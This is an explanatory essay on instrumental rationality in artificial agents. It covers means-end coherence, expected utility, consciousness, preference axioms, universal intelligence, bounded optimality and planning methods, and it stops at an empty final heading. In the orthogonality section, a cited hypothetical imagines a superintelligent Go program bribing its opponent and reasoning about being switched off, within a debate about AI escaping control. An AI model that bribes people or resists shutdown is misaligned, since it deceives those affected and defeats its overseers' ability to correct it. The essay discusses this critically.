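# Instrumental rationality in artificial agents: means-end reasoning without consciousness

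## What do instrumental rationality and consciousness mean?

Instrumental rationality is skill in choosing suitable means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. People show it when they take an earlier train to be on time for a meeting, and many animals seem to show it too. Engineers now build machines that find routes, win board games and carry out tasks on a computer. People readily describe these machines in the same terms, saying for example that a chess program gives up a pawn because it wants the queen. They disagree about how literally to take such descriptions, partly because of consciousness. When a person reasons about what to do, the reasoning usually comes with conscious experience, but it is not obvious whether the experience is part of the reasoning or only accompanies it in creatures like us.

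### Ends and means

An end, or goal, is what an agent is trying to bring about. A means is an action, or a state reached by acting, that helps to bring about the end. Often the help is causal, as when flicking a switch lights a room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives other kinds: playing one measure is part of playing the sonata, registering for a conference meets a precondition of attending it, and vaccination prevents an illness that might have stopped a pupil from completing the school year. A means only needs to have some chance of helping.

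The definition does not require the end to be good. The economist Amartya Sen imagined an instrumental rationalist who sees a man cutting off his toes with a blunt knife and advises him to use a sharper one. The philosopher David Hume held that no end, not even preferring the world's destruction to a scratched finger, is contrary to reason unless it rests on a false belief. The sociologist Max Weber reserved the term "instrumentally rational" for action chosen for its expected results, and distinguished it from "value-rational" action, which people perform because they believe in the worth of the act itself. One can accept the definition without agreeing with Hume, because there may also be moral or prudential requirements on ends, separate from skill with means.

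### Two questions in one word

Asking whether an agent is rational can mean asking whether its attitudes and actions fit together, or whether it has reason to act as it does. The standard case for telling these apart comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons* (1979). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams found it very odd to say that the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it; the man only thinks he has one. Yet if he does drink it, his desire for gin and his belief that the bottle contains gin explain the act just as they would if the belief were true, and he acts rationally relative to that false belief.

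What is rational for an agent to do can differ from what the agent ought to do, even when all the agent's beliefs are true. Suppose a madman's strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, and he knows that pressing a certain button will do it. Pressing the button fits everything he wants and believes. He also ought to press it if reasons for action come from the agent's desires, but presumably not if they come from what is valuable independently of those desires.

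Fit can be narrow, between one intention and another, or wide, between an intention and the agent's desires as a whole. For example, a man whose strongest desire is for health intends, out of habit, to smoke, and so he intends to light a cigarette. His intention to light it fits his intention to smoke, but neither fits his desires as a whole.

When comparing agents, it helps to define instrumental rationality by the question about fit, as adopting suitable means to one's ends given what one believes. On this reading, the gin drinker chose his means sensibly but was badly informed. Poor choice of means and bad information need different remedies, and an observer who sees only the bad result cannot tell which occurred.

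### Means-end coherence

Instrumental rationality requires at least means-end coherence, which is not intending an end while refusing the means one believes necessary for it. The philosopher John Broome gives an example in which this coherence fails without any false belief to explain it. A guest in a burning hotel intends to live and knows that the only escape is through the open window, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames kill him.

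The exact statement takes more care. An agent is incoherent in this way if, at a single time,

- it intends the end,
- it believes that it will achieve the end only if it intends the means at that time, and
- it does not intend the means.

The middle condition is detailed because looser versions would wrongly count people as incoherent. Someone who intends to go to Alaska and knows that a flight would get her there may reasonably not intend to fly, because she plans to go by sea. So the condition should cover only means that the person believes are *necessary*. A dentist who believes that she cannot remove a tooth without causing pain need not intend the pain, which will come whether she intends it or not, but she does have to intend to use her instruments. So the person must believe that *intending* the means is necessary. A new doctoral student knows that she will eventually have to intend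 to submit the final paperwork, but she can leave that for later and trust herself to do it. So the person must believe that the intention is necessary *now*. As the philosopher Joseph Raz observed, opportunities for incoherence may be very rare under these conditions.

Immanuel Kant stated an earlier form of this principle, that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means within his power, to the extent that he acts rationally. He applied it equally to a doctor and a poisoner.

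An agent can resolve means-end incoherence in more than one way. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If this intention and belief were enough to require the means, rationality would require him to intend murder. Many philosophers therefore interpret the requirement as prohibiting a combination: intending an end, believing that a means is necessary for it, and not intending that means. The ruler can avoid this combination by intending the killing, revising his belief, or giving up his intention to stay in power, and coherence alone doesn't favour any of the three.

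Philosophers agree less about why incoherence is a fault. Michael Bratman attributes it to a failure of self-governance, and others attribute it to inconsistent beliefs about what one will do. Raz treats it as a sign that an agent is functioning badly, whether or not the agent had a reason to act differently on that occasion. Raz's account probably applies most easily to machines, since we can say that a device functions badly without assuming that it responds to reasons.

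### Means that may fail

Coherence concerns the means an agent believes necessary, and belief here is all or nothing. But many choices involve uncertainty. For example, someone may believe that he will arrive on time only if he steals his neighbour's car, which he will not do, but also see a very small chance of making it by bicycle. Handling such cases requires degrees of confidence and some measure of how much each outcome matters.

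Expected utility theory supplies both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, though it has critics, who object for instance that it misjudges reasonable aversion to risk. The theory assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, which measures how far the agent prefers that outcome to the others. The expected utility of an action is the sum of these numbers, each weighted by the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action:

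EU(action) = Σ P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

The agent should choose the action with the highest total. The encyclopedia's companion entry on expected utility, also titled *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, gives an example. A walker wants a pleasant walk and can take an umbrella or leave it at home. The chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, she stays dry but encumbered in any weather, a utility of 5. Without it, she gets wet if it rains (0) and stays dry and unencumbered if it doesn't (10).

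- Taking it: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- Leaving it: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

So she should take the umbrella. If the three utilities change from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8, she still likes being dry and free best and being wet least, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so she should leave it. Her best choice therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their ranking.

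Utility in this sense can reflect unselfish preferences. A parent may prefer his own death to his child's, in which case his own death has the higher utility for him. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, and in their sense an agent that felt nothing would have no utilities of its own. Contemporary decision theorists typically use the word to mean preference, and showing that preferring one outcome to another requires feeling anything takes a further argument.

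### Two concepts of consciousness

"Consciousness" also has several senses, and the usual way to distinguish them comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). One of them, phenomenal consciousness, is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Block admits that he cannot define this without circularity and can only point to examples, such as seeing, smelling, being in pain, and having thoughts and desires.

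A state is access conscious if a representation of its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block does not require the control of speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access conscious states. Access consciousness is a functional notion because it depends on what the representation does, or is ready to do, in the system that contains it.

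The two kinds of consciousness usually occur together, and only unusual cases separate them. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex have blind areas in their visual field. If an experimenter flashes a line there and asks what they saw, they answer "nothing", but some can reliably guess whether the line was vertical or horizontal when told to. People with this condition, called blindsight, seem to lack both kinds of consciousness of the line, because they report seeing nothing and cannot reason from the information until they hear their own guess. Block then imagines a "superblindsighter" who learns to prompt himself to guess. The knowledge that there is a line pops into his thoughts, and he can reason and act on it, though he insists that he sees nothing. His visual state would be access conscious without being phenomenally conscious. Block also describes the reverse case, in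 which someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On Block's account, she experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon.

Block knew of no actual superblindsighter, and his description of the drill is open to challenge. But his main point, which depends on neither case, is that blindsight does not show that consciousness serves to make information usable in reasoning. Several writers had argued that it does, because blindsight patients are not conscious of the line and cannot reason about it. The patients lack access to the information as well as experience of the line. Lacking access means, by definition, being unable to use the information in reasoning, and whether the missing experience contributes to that failure remains to be shown.

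Researchers disagree about whether conscious experience involves anything beyond access to information. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes commentaries on both sides. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache argue that being conscious of something consists in that information entering a "global workspace", a shared channel that makes it available throughout the brain. They expect the supposed extra problem of explaining experience to disappear. Patrick Butlin and colleagues report that researchers generally accept access consciousness and phenomenal consciousness as two concepts, but disagree about whether they refer to different things. They add that access consciousness in a machine is widely thought possible in principle, while phenomenal consciousness is much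 more controversial.

Conscious deliberation involves both kinds of consciousness, because it is weighing options step by step in thoughts that are both accessible and experienced. For example, a woman with a job offer in Alaska considers flying, works out that the fare exceeds what she would earn there, remembers that a merchant ship will take her free, and settles on the ship. Each thought is available as a premise for the next, and there is something it is like for her to think it. Deliberation can do more than find a way to cause a wanted effect. Williams mentions looking for the most convenient or economical way to satisfy a desire, arranging several desires in time so that all can be met, and deciding what would make an evening entertaining. These are all uses of information, so they fall under access, but how much the experience contributes to them is a separate question.

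### The key and the door

A small puzzle from AI research shows how the terms relate. An agent has to reach a goal square in a grid that contains walls, but a locked door blocks the way and the key is elsewhere in the grid. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a version in which the agent picks up the key automatically when it moves onto the key's square, and the door opens once the agent stands next to it with the key. One sample layout puts the agent at (2,1), the door at (3,3), the goal at (4,3) and the key at (2,5). To get the key, the agent has to go past the line of the door, away from the goal, and then come back.

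The agent's end is to be on the goal square, and its means are fetching the key and using it to open the door. The relevant belief is that it will reach the goal only if it goes for the key. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) includes a version for agents that learn from reward. The agent in that version is rewarded for reaching the goal but not for collecting the key or unlocking the door, so the key has value for it only as a means to the goal.

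Small changes to the grid reproduce the earlier cases. If there is a second, open route to the goal, the key is like the flight to Alaska, and an agent that ignores it is not incoherent. If the key lies on the only path to the door, the agent will pick it up just by walking there and need not intend to, just as the dentist need not intend the pain. If the object marked as a key does not fit the lock and the agent cannot know this, its detour is a mistake like the gin drinker's. And if the agent has reaching the goal as its end, believes that it must go for the key now, and does not move to get it, it is like the guest on the windowsill.

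This description includes squares, moves, a reward in one version, and a belief about what leads to what, but no mention of experience. Someone may still doubt that a program can believe or intend anything, and may think that only a conscious being could. That doubt has to rest on a view about what beliefs and intentions are, because the puzzle gives no grounds for it.

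## What would make a machine's instrumental rationality high?

An agent in the grid puzzle is means-end coherent if it goes for the key when it believes it needs it to reach its goal. But a program could do this and still fail at every other task. To compare the instrumental rationality of two machines, we also need a standard of doing well. Researchers have proposed standards based on how consistent an agent's preferences are, how much it achieves, how well it uses its computing power, and which abilities it reasons with.

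### Consistent preferences

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory. They considered preferences among lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An observer can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

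- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when both come with the same chance of getting Z instead.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better for it than Y when X is likely enough, and worse than Y when Z is likely enough.

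The agent need not calculate with numbers. If its preferences satisfy the axioms, utilities that fit them exist, whatever goes on inside it.

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades in which an agent with inconsistent preferences keeps losing money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, shows how a sensible person might come to have such preferences. A coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases she prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. Call the cups with one, two and three lumps A, B and C. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose she will pay a dollar for any swap she prefers, and starts with A and $100.

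- She pays a dollar to swap A for C and has $99.
- She pays a dollar to swap C for B and has $98.
- She pays a dollar to swap B for A and has $97.

She now holds the cup she started with. After 33 rounds she has one dollar left. Researchers can look for cycles like this in anything that makes choices, including language models.

If she knows the three offers in advance, she can escape. She foresees that once she holds B she will pay to return to A, so accepting B means ending up with A and three dollars less. She prefers to stop at C. But Gustafsson describes a pump that works even on someone with foresight. The seller first offers to leave her alone if she pays a dollar and keeps A. If she refuses, he offers B for A at no charge, and if she refuses again, he offers C for A. He leaves once she accepts any offer. At the last offer she would take C, so the offer before it is in effect a choice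 between B and C, and she would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and A less a dollar, and she pays. She could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer, but given her preferences, she would not carry out that plan.

A more general objection is that almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. An observer can describe the coffee drinker as a perfect maximiser by assigning a utility of 1 to exactly the swaps she made and 0 to every other course of events. The same method works for a machine that twitches at random, and for a stone. The standard rules out some behaviour only if we restrict what utility can depend on, for example to the cup and the money she has at the end. Paying three dollars to end up with the same cup then counts as a loss. This restriction is reasonable for coffee, but it is an assumption about what the agent cares about that does not come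 from the axioms.

Some writers on AI safety argue that advanced machines would be expected-utility maximisers because they would presumably avoid dominated strategies, which are worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. These writers cite "coherence theorems", which they take to show that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow such a strategy. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) examined the theorems they cite and found that none of them shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which concern bets that are certain to lose money, constrain an agent's degrees of belief and not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

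Thornley mainly doubts completeness. Suppose an agent prefers neither a Fabergé egg to its wedding album nor the album to the egg. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference, it has a "preferential gap", and its preferences are incomplete. It might then swap the egg and dollar for the album, and the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. But its preferences do not force it to make both swaps, and it can avoid the loss by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, it would keep the album after giving up the egg and dollar. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they do not show that this agent must obey those axioms either.

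A critic in the comments under the post offered a theorem that if an agent has a price for every switch between possible worlds, and no series of switches can drain it of money, its preferences cannot be cyclic. The critic granted that requiring a price for every switch assumes complete preferences, and Thornley replied that ruling out cycles falls far short of showing that the agent maximises expected utility. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics but not about whether anyone had made a serious mistake. A later post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, made the general claim precise and proved it false. An agent can therefore lose money because its preferences are cyclic, but need not lose any because they are incomplete.

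A machine can also be consistent without knowing anything about the world. If it is wrongly certain that the key opens nothing, it will ignore the key and never unlock the door, but it may still satisfy every axiom.

### Success across many environments

A standard based on results would catch that machine. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and extracted a common core, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned it into a formula:

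Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- Υ(π), written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.
- π is the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each action in the light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
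- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits about one in a million.

One of Legg and Hutter's sample environments is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward each turn. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next turn earns sixteen times as much as resting. An agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom, apart from any random moves, while one that adds up the next two rewards will climb. A high score therefore requires taking steps that earn no immediate reward but lead to a larger one later.

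High instrumental rationality also requires breadth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked well after each observation scores higher.

Averaging over environments also reduces the effect of luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to one ten-dollar note after another and asks "Yes or no?" Saying yes has won the note every time, so a sensible player says yes again in the thirteenth round, and the questioner shoots him. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and survived. Across many environments, however, players who notice patterns usually do better.

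Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because nobody can calculate K in general. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of these keep running, and no general method can tell whether they will eventually produce the right output or never stop. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, is uncomputable for the same reason. Legg and Hutter offer a definition rather than a test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) proposes a substitute that researchers can apply to real agents.

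The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects the reason for the weighting, which is Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. The objection seems fair, since a short program may describe an environment that no agent will ever meet. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure length. Changing the language alters each K by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small. But a ten-bit change alters a weight by a factor of 1,024, which could reverse the ranking of two agents.

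### The best program for a given machine

Legg and Hutter's agent and environment take turns, so the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks. In timed chess, however, the clock runs while a player thinks. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that a program may be certain to find the right chess move but take 10^50 times too long to do so. Perfect rationality, which means taking the action with the highest expected utility at every instant, is impossible in all but trivial environments because working out the action takes time. An agent could first work out how long to think about a decision, but that takes time too.

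Russell and Subramanian therefore look for the best program instead of the best action. They call an agent bounded-optimal if it runs the program

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over every program l in L_M

M is the machine, and L_M is the set of programs it can run. E is now a set of environments with a probability for each, and V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on machine M in those environments. "Argmax" picks out the program with the highest value. Because the choice is only among programs the machine can run, the machine can always meet this standard.

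A numerical example from the same paper shows why a quick rule can beat a full calculation. An agent has three decision rules, and slower rules make better decisions. The deadline may fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, with every moment equally likely, and a rule that hasn't finished by then is worth nothing. If the agent runs just one rule, the values are:

| Time the rule needs | Quality of its decision | Chance of finishing | Expected value |
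|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 seconds | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |

The five-second rule beats the seven-second rule even though it makes worse decisions. If the agent knew the deadline was four seconds, the crude two-second rule would be best, because it is the only one that would finish in time.

An agent can also run several rules in order and act on the best result it has when time runs out. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. With letters about ten seconds apart, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware.

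Bounded optimality is relative to a machine, so it measures how well a program uses its hardware, not how much the system can do. A thermostat may run the best program its circuits allow and still have very little instrumental rationality, while a far more capable system may run a worse program than its hardware allows. The standard also needs a utility function, which Russell and Subramanian treat as external to the agent and part of the problem its designer has to solve. They put no condition on the agent's inner life; they judge it first by its behaviour and leave open whether any thinking lies behind it.

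### Skill with means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) focuses on the abilities that produce results. In *The Superintelligent Will*, he uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which he describes as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". In the key puzzle, an agent with this skill predicts that the door will open if it has the key, works back from the goal square to the key, and puts the steps in order. Machines can do this with search algorithms, among other methods.

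This standard is probably the closest of the four to what people ordinarily mean by instrumental rationality, and it explains why an agent that reaches its goal by accident shows no skill. But Bostrom gives no scale for comparing agents. One agent may predict very well but plan badly, while another does the reverse. To say which is more skilled overall, we would have to set them tasks and compare the results, which again requires deciding which environments to use and how much time to allow.

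### Can any end go with any skill?

None of these standards restricts what the end may be. Bostrom makes this explicit in his orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, an end it pursues for its own sake. A very intelligent machine might aim only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom says "almost" because there are a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

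The main argument for the thesis is that an agent can use the same search for good plans to pursue any goal. In Legg and Hutter's framework, for example, changing what the environment rewards gives the same learning agent a different goal. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible and not just theoretical constructions like AIXI.

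Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot motivate action, so on his view an intelligent agent could discover what is worth doing without being moved to do it. Bostrom argues that the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong, because the agent might have some other desire strong enough to override such beliefs, or might be very intelligent without ever forming them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at arranging his life so that his pains fall on Tuesdays.

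The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom notes that giving a machine a chosen goal might still be difficult, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers for defending the claim about possibility and then relying on a stronger one about what is likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes more cautiously that training a system to be very good at means-end reasoning does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls an absolute separation of intelligence from values highly unrealistic, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve an organism's needs, and what it learns therefore depends on what it needs. That is a good reason to expect skills and goals to develop together in animals, and perhaps in trained machines, but it doesn't show that other combinations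 are impossible.

### Reflecting on goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach given goals. They doubt that it holds for human-like general intelligence, because people also reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. They criticize the argument that superintelligent machines threaten humanity because they would be beyond our control and might have any goal. They think that only a machine with general intelligence would escape control, and that such a machine could reconsider its goals.

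Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. In the usual stories about such machines, it could work out that a bribe would make its opponent lose, or that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Since this reasoning already goes well beyond the board, they ask why the program could not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Ruling out that further step seems arbitrary to them.

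The line looks less arbitrary if we consider how the program would come to such thoughts. A wide enough search for ways to win will turn up bribes and off switches because they affect whether the program wins, whereas the greater importance of other things does not. The program might well represent that people care about other things, because this helps to predict them, and still choose every action by its effect on winning. Müller and Cannon also describe a general who gives up a battle in order to win the war. She revises a goal because it no longer serves a further goal, which is ordinary reasoning about means. To give up an end that she holds for its own sake, she would need some other standard for judging ends, and that standard would have to motivate her.

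People may have such a standard, and Müller and Cannon are right that people change their goals on reflection. Müller and Cannon also suspect that a machine could not be superintelligent about means without understanding ethical reflection. They may be right, but understanding a moral consideration is not obviously the same as caring about it. Kant thought that greater rationality improves moral motivation as well as insight, and Hume disagreed. If Kant was right, orthogonality may fail for general intelligence, though it would still hold for skill with means, as Müller and Cannon accept.

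A pointless end does not make a machine any worse at finding means. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, would not call a machine intelligent if it took sophisticated means to pointless ends, and they want designers to build machines that also reason about which ends are good. This may be sensible advice about what to build.

### Is it a distinct kind of rationality?

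In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) doubts that skill with means is a separate kind of rationality. On his view, reasons to take the means come from the value of the end, whether or not anyone has adopted it. A mother who cares only about her career still has a reason to buy food for her two-year-old, and deciding to kill someone does not give a would-be murderer a reason to buy poison. Yet something has gone wrong with a woman who has resolved to buy a car and knows she must make an offer, but never intends to make one. This is true even if she would be better off without the car. Raz explains her failure as a malfunction in her capacity to respond to reasons as she sees them. The standards for sound deliberation also cover when to stop deliberating and when to keep or reconsider a conclusion, so he sees no need for a special kind of rationality that deals only with means.

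Some of this carries over to machines easily. A bounded-optimal program, for instance, has to stop deliberating at the right time. Engineers can also measure how well a program finds means without deciding whether this is a distinct kind of rationality. But Raz also holds that having an end involves believing it worth having, at least other things being equal. A program that moves towards a goal square without any view of its worth would then have no end in his sense. If it failed to fetch the key, it would only be malfunctioning, like a stalled engine, and Raz would have no grounds for calling it irrational.

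## How does a machine work out means to an end?

Programs find means to an end in different ways. Some work backwards from the goal, some calculate the value of each situation, some try out moves in a model of the world, and some have simply learned what to do. Any of these methods can get an agent through a locked door, so they are easiest to compare on one small puzzle.

A corridor is five squares long. From left to right, the squares contain the key, the agent, nothing, the locked door and the goal. The agent can step left, step right, or pick up the key when it stands on the key's square. Each action takes one turn, including the pick-up, which was automatic in the earlier version. As before, the door opens once the agent is next to it with the key. A step into a wall or a locked door leaves the agent where it was. The quickest solution takes six turns: step left, pick up the key, and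 step right four times.

### Working back from the goal

In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, one of the first programs meant to solve problems of many kinds. As UT Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)* describes it, the program needs a start state, a goal state, and a set of operators that change one state into another. It also needs a procedure for finding differences between states, and a table that connects each kind of difference with operators that may reduce it. Its method, means-ends analysis, goes like this:

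1. Compare the current state with the goal and find a difference.
2. Look up an operator that reduces the difference.
3. If the operator's preconditions don't hold yet, make them subgoals and use the same method on each.
4. When they hold, apply the operator and return to step 1.

In the corridor, the first difference is that the agent is not on the goal square. Stepping right would reduce it, but the locked door is in the way, so opening the door becomes a subgoal. That requires standing next to the door with the key. The agent has no key, so getting it becomes another subgoal, which requires standing on the key's square. Nothing blocks a step to the left, so the program can start there. It then carries out the steps of the plan in the reverse of the order in which it found them.

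The agent walks away from the goal because it has subgoals. If the program measured difference only by the number of squares left, it would step right once and get stuck. The order of the subgoals also matters. A program that dealt with "stand next to the door" before "have the key" would take eight turns, because it would walk to the door, back to the key and then to the door again.

Means-ends analysis depends on a programmer who knows which operators reduce which differences. In this simple form, it also does not account for how likely an operator is to work or whether a goal is worth the effort of reaching it.

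### Putting a value on each situation

A Markov decision process describes a problem in a way that includes both. It consists of

- a set of states,
- a set of actions,
- the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′,
- a reward R(s, a, s′) for that step, and
- a discount γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The state therefore has to include every fact that affects what happens next. In the corridor, those facts are the agent's position and whether it has the key.

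Suppose the only reward is 1, for entering the goal square, and let γ be 0.9. A reward on the first turn counts in full, and each turn of delay multiplies it by 0.9. The six-turn route that picks up the key is then worth 0.9^5, or about 0.59, while walking into the locked door forever is worth 0.

To find the best action in every state, we can use an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

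V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)], added up over every s′

V(s) is the value of state s to an agent that acts as well as possible from then on. The equation sets it equal to the immediate reward from the best action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. This breaks one long problem into a series of short ones, which we can solve in the corridor by starting at the goal and working back.

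| Where the agent is | Has the key? | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the doorway | Yes | Step right | 1 |
| Next to the door | Yes | Step right | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| At the start | Yes | Step right | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| On the key's square | Yes | Step right | 0.9 × 0.81 ≈ 0.73 |
| On the key's square | No | Pick up the key | 0.9 × 0.729 ≈ 0.66 |
| At the start | No | Step left | 0.9 × 0.656 ≈ 0.59 |
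| Next to the door | No | Step left | 0.9 × 0.590 ≈ 0.53 |

When the agent doesn't have the key, the square next to the door has a lower value than the square where the key lies, even though the door square is closer to the goal. The key's square gets its value entirely from what the agent can do afterwards, so that value is a fair numerical representation of being a means to an end.

The same equation handles uncertainty. If picking up the key worked only half the time, the value V of standing on its square without it would be 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.729 + 0.5 × V), because a failure leaves the agent where it was. Solving for V gives about 0.60, down from 0.66 when picking up the key always works. In larger problems, the values of many states depend on each other in this way, so programs usually start with guesses and apply the equation repeatedly until the values barely change.

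### Planning with a model or using stored values

With the door gone, an agent can reach the goal in three steps to the right, a route worth 0.9², or 0.81. Whether it takes this route depends on how it arrived at its old behaviour.

One kind of agent has a world model, which here means the probabilities and rewards in the list above. When it detects that the door is gone, it corrects the model, repeats the calculation and goes right on its next attempt, even though it has never taken that route.

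Another kind of agent keeps only a table of how much each action has turned out to be worth in each state. In Q-learning, a common way to fill in this table, the agent acts and then moves the action's stored value towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. It doesn't need to estimate where actions lead. After enough practice in the original corridor, its table gives 0.59 for stepping left from the start and 0.48 for stepping right, because after stepping right the agent has to come back.

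Removing the door changes neither number, so the agent keeps fetching the key. The reward still comes on the sixth turn, so nothing along the old route conflicts with the table. The agent will find the shortcut only if it sometimes tries actions that look worse, as designers usually make such agents do.

Even then, the increase in value spreads back to the start slowly. Suppose each update replaces the old value completely. The first time the agent wanders through the empty doorway, only the value of the last step, from the doorway to the goal, goes up. The second visit raises the value of the step before it. The value of stepping right from the start rises to 0.81 and overtakes that of stepping left only on the third visit. The agent would need more visits if each update were smaller, and fewer if it updated several steps at once.

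The planner, too, will fetch the key if it doesn't notice that the door has gone. It also needs time to calculate, and Russell and Subramanian's example of the ten-second deadline showed how a slow method can lose to a quick one. In a corridor that never changes, the table takes less computation and both agents behave identically, so experimenters who want to tell them apart change something, as psychologists do when they make a reward worthless to a rat and watch whether the rat still works for it.

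### Searching a tree

Chess has too many states for a program to calculate a value for each one. Even looking ahead takes a lot of computation. With the corridor's three actions, there are 729 possible sequences of six turns, but with 30 legal moves at each turn, there would be 729 million. A program therefore has to choose which sequences to examine.

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, makes the choice with a neural network. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the same design in Leela Chess Zero, currently the strongest chess engine built on a neural network. For any position, the network gives a probability for each legal move, which serves as a first guess at what is worth examining, and a prediction of how the game will end. Before each move, the program repeats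 three steps many times:

1. Starting from the present position, follow a line of moves, favouring moves that the network rates as likely or that have led to good predictions so far.
2. On reaching a position that is new to the search, run the network on it.
3. Carry the predicted result back along the line and update the average for each move in it.

The program then plays the move its search has visited most often. Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of only 2 per cent. The search will rarely visit it at first. But if those few visits lead to positions in which the opponent has almost lost, the sacrifice's average value rises, the search returns to it more often, and the program may well play it.

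Training on these games adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the shares of visits in the search, and its predictions closer to the actual results. The network gradually learns to suggest moves that once took a long search to find, so later searches can look further. AlphaZero thus combines the two kinds of agent from the corridor, because it plans with the rules of the game as its world model and stores the results of planning in its network. A later program, MuZero, searches with a learned model instead of the rules.

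### The loop of a language-model agent

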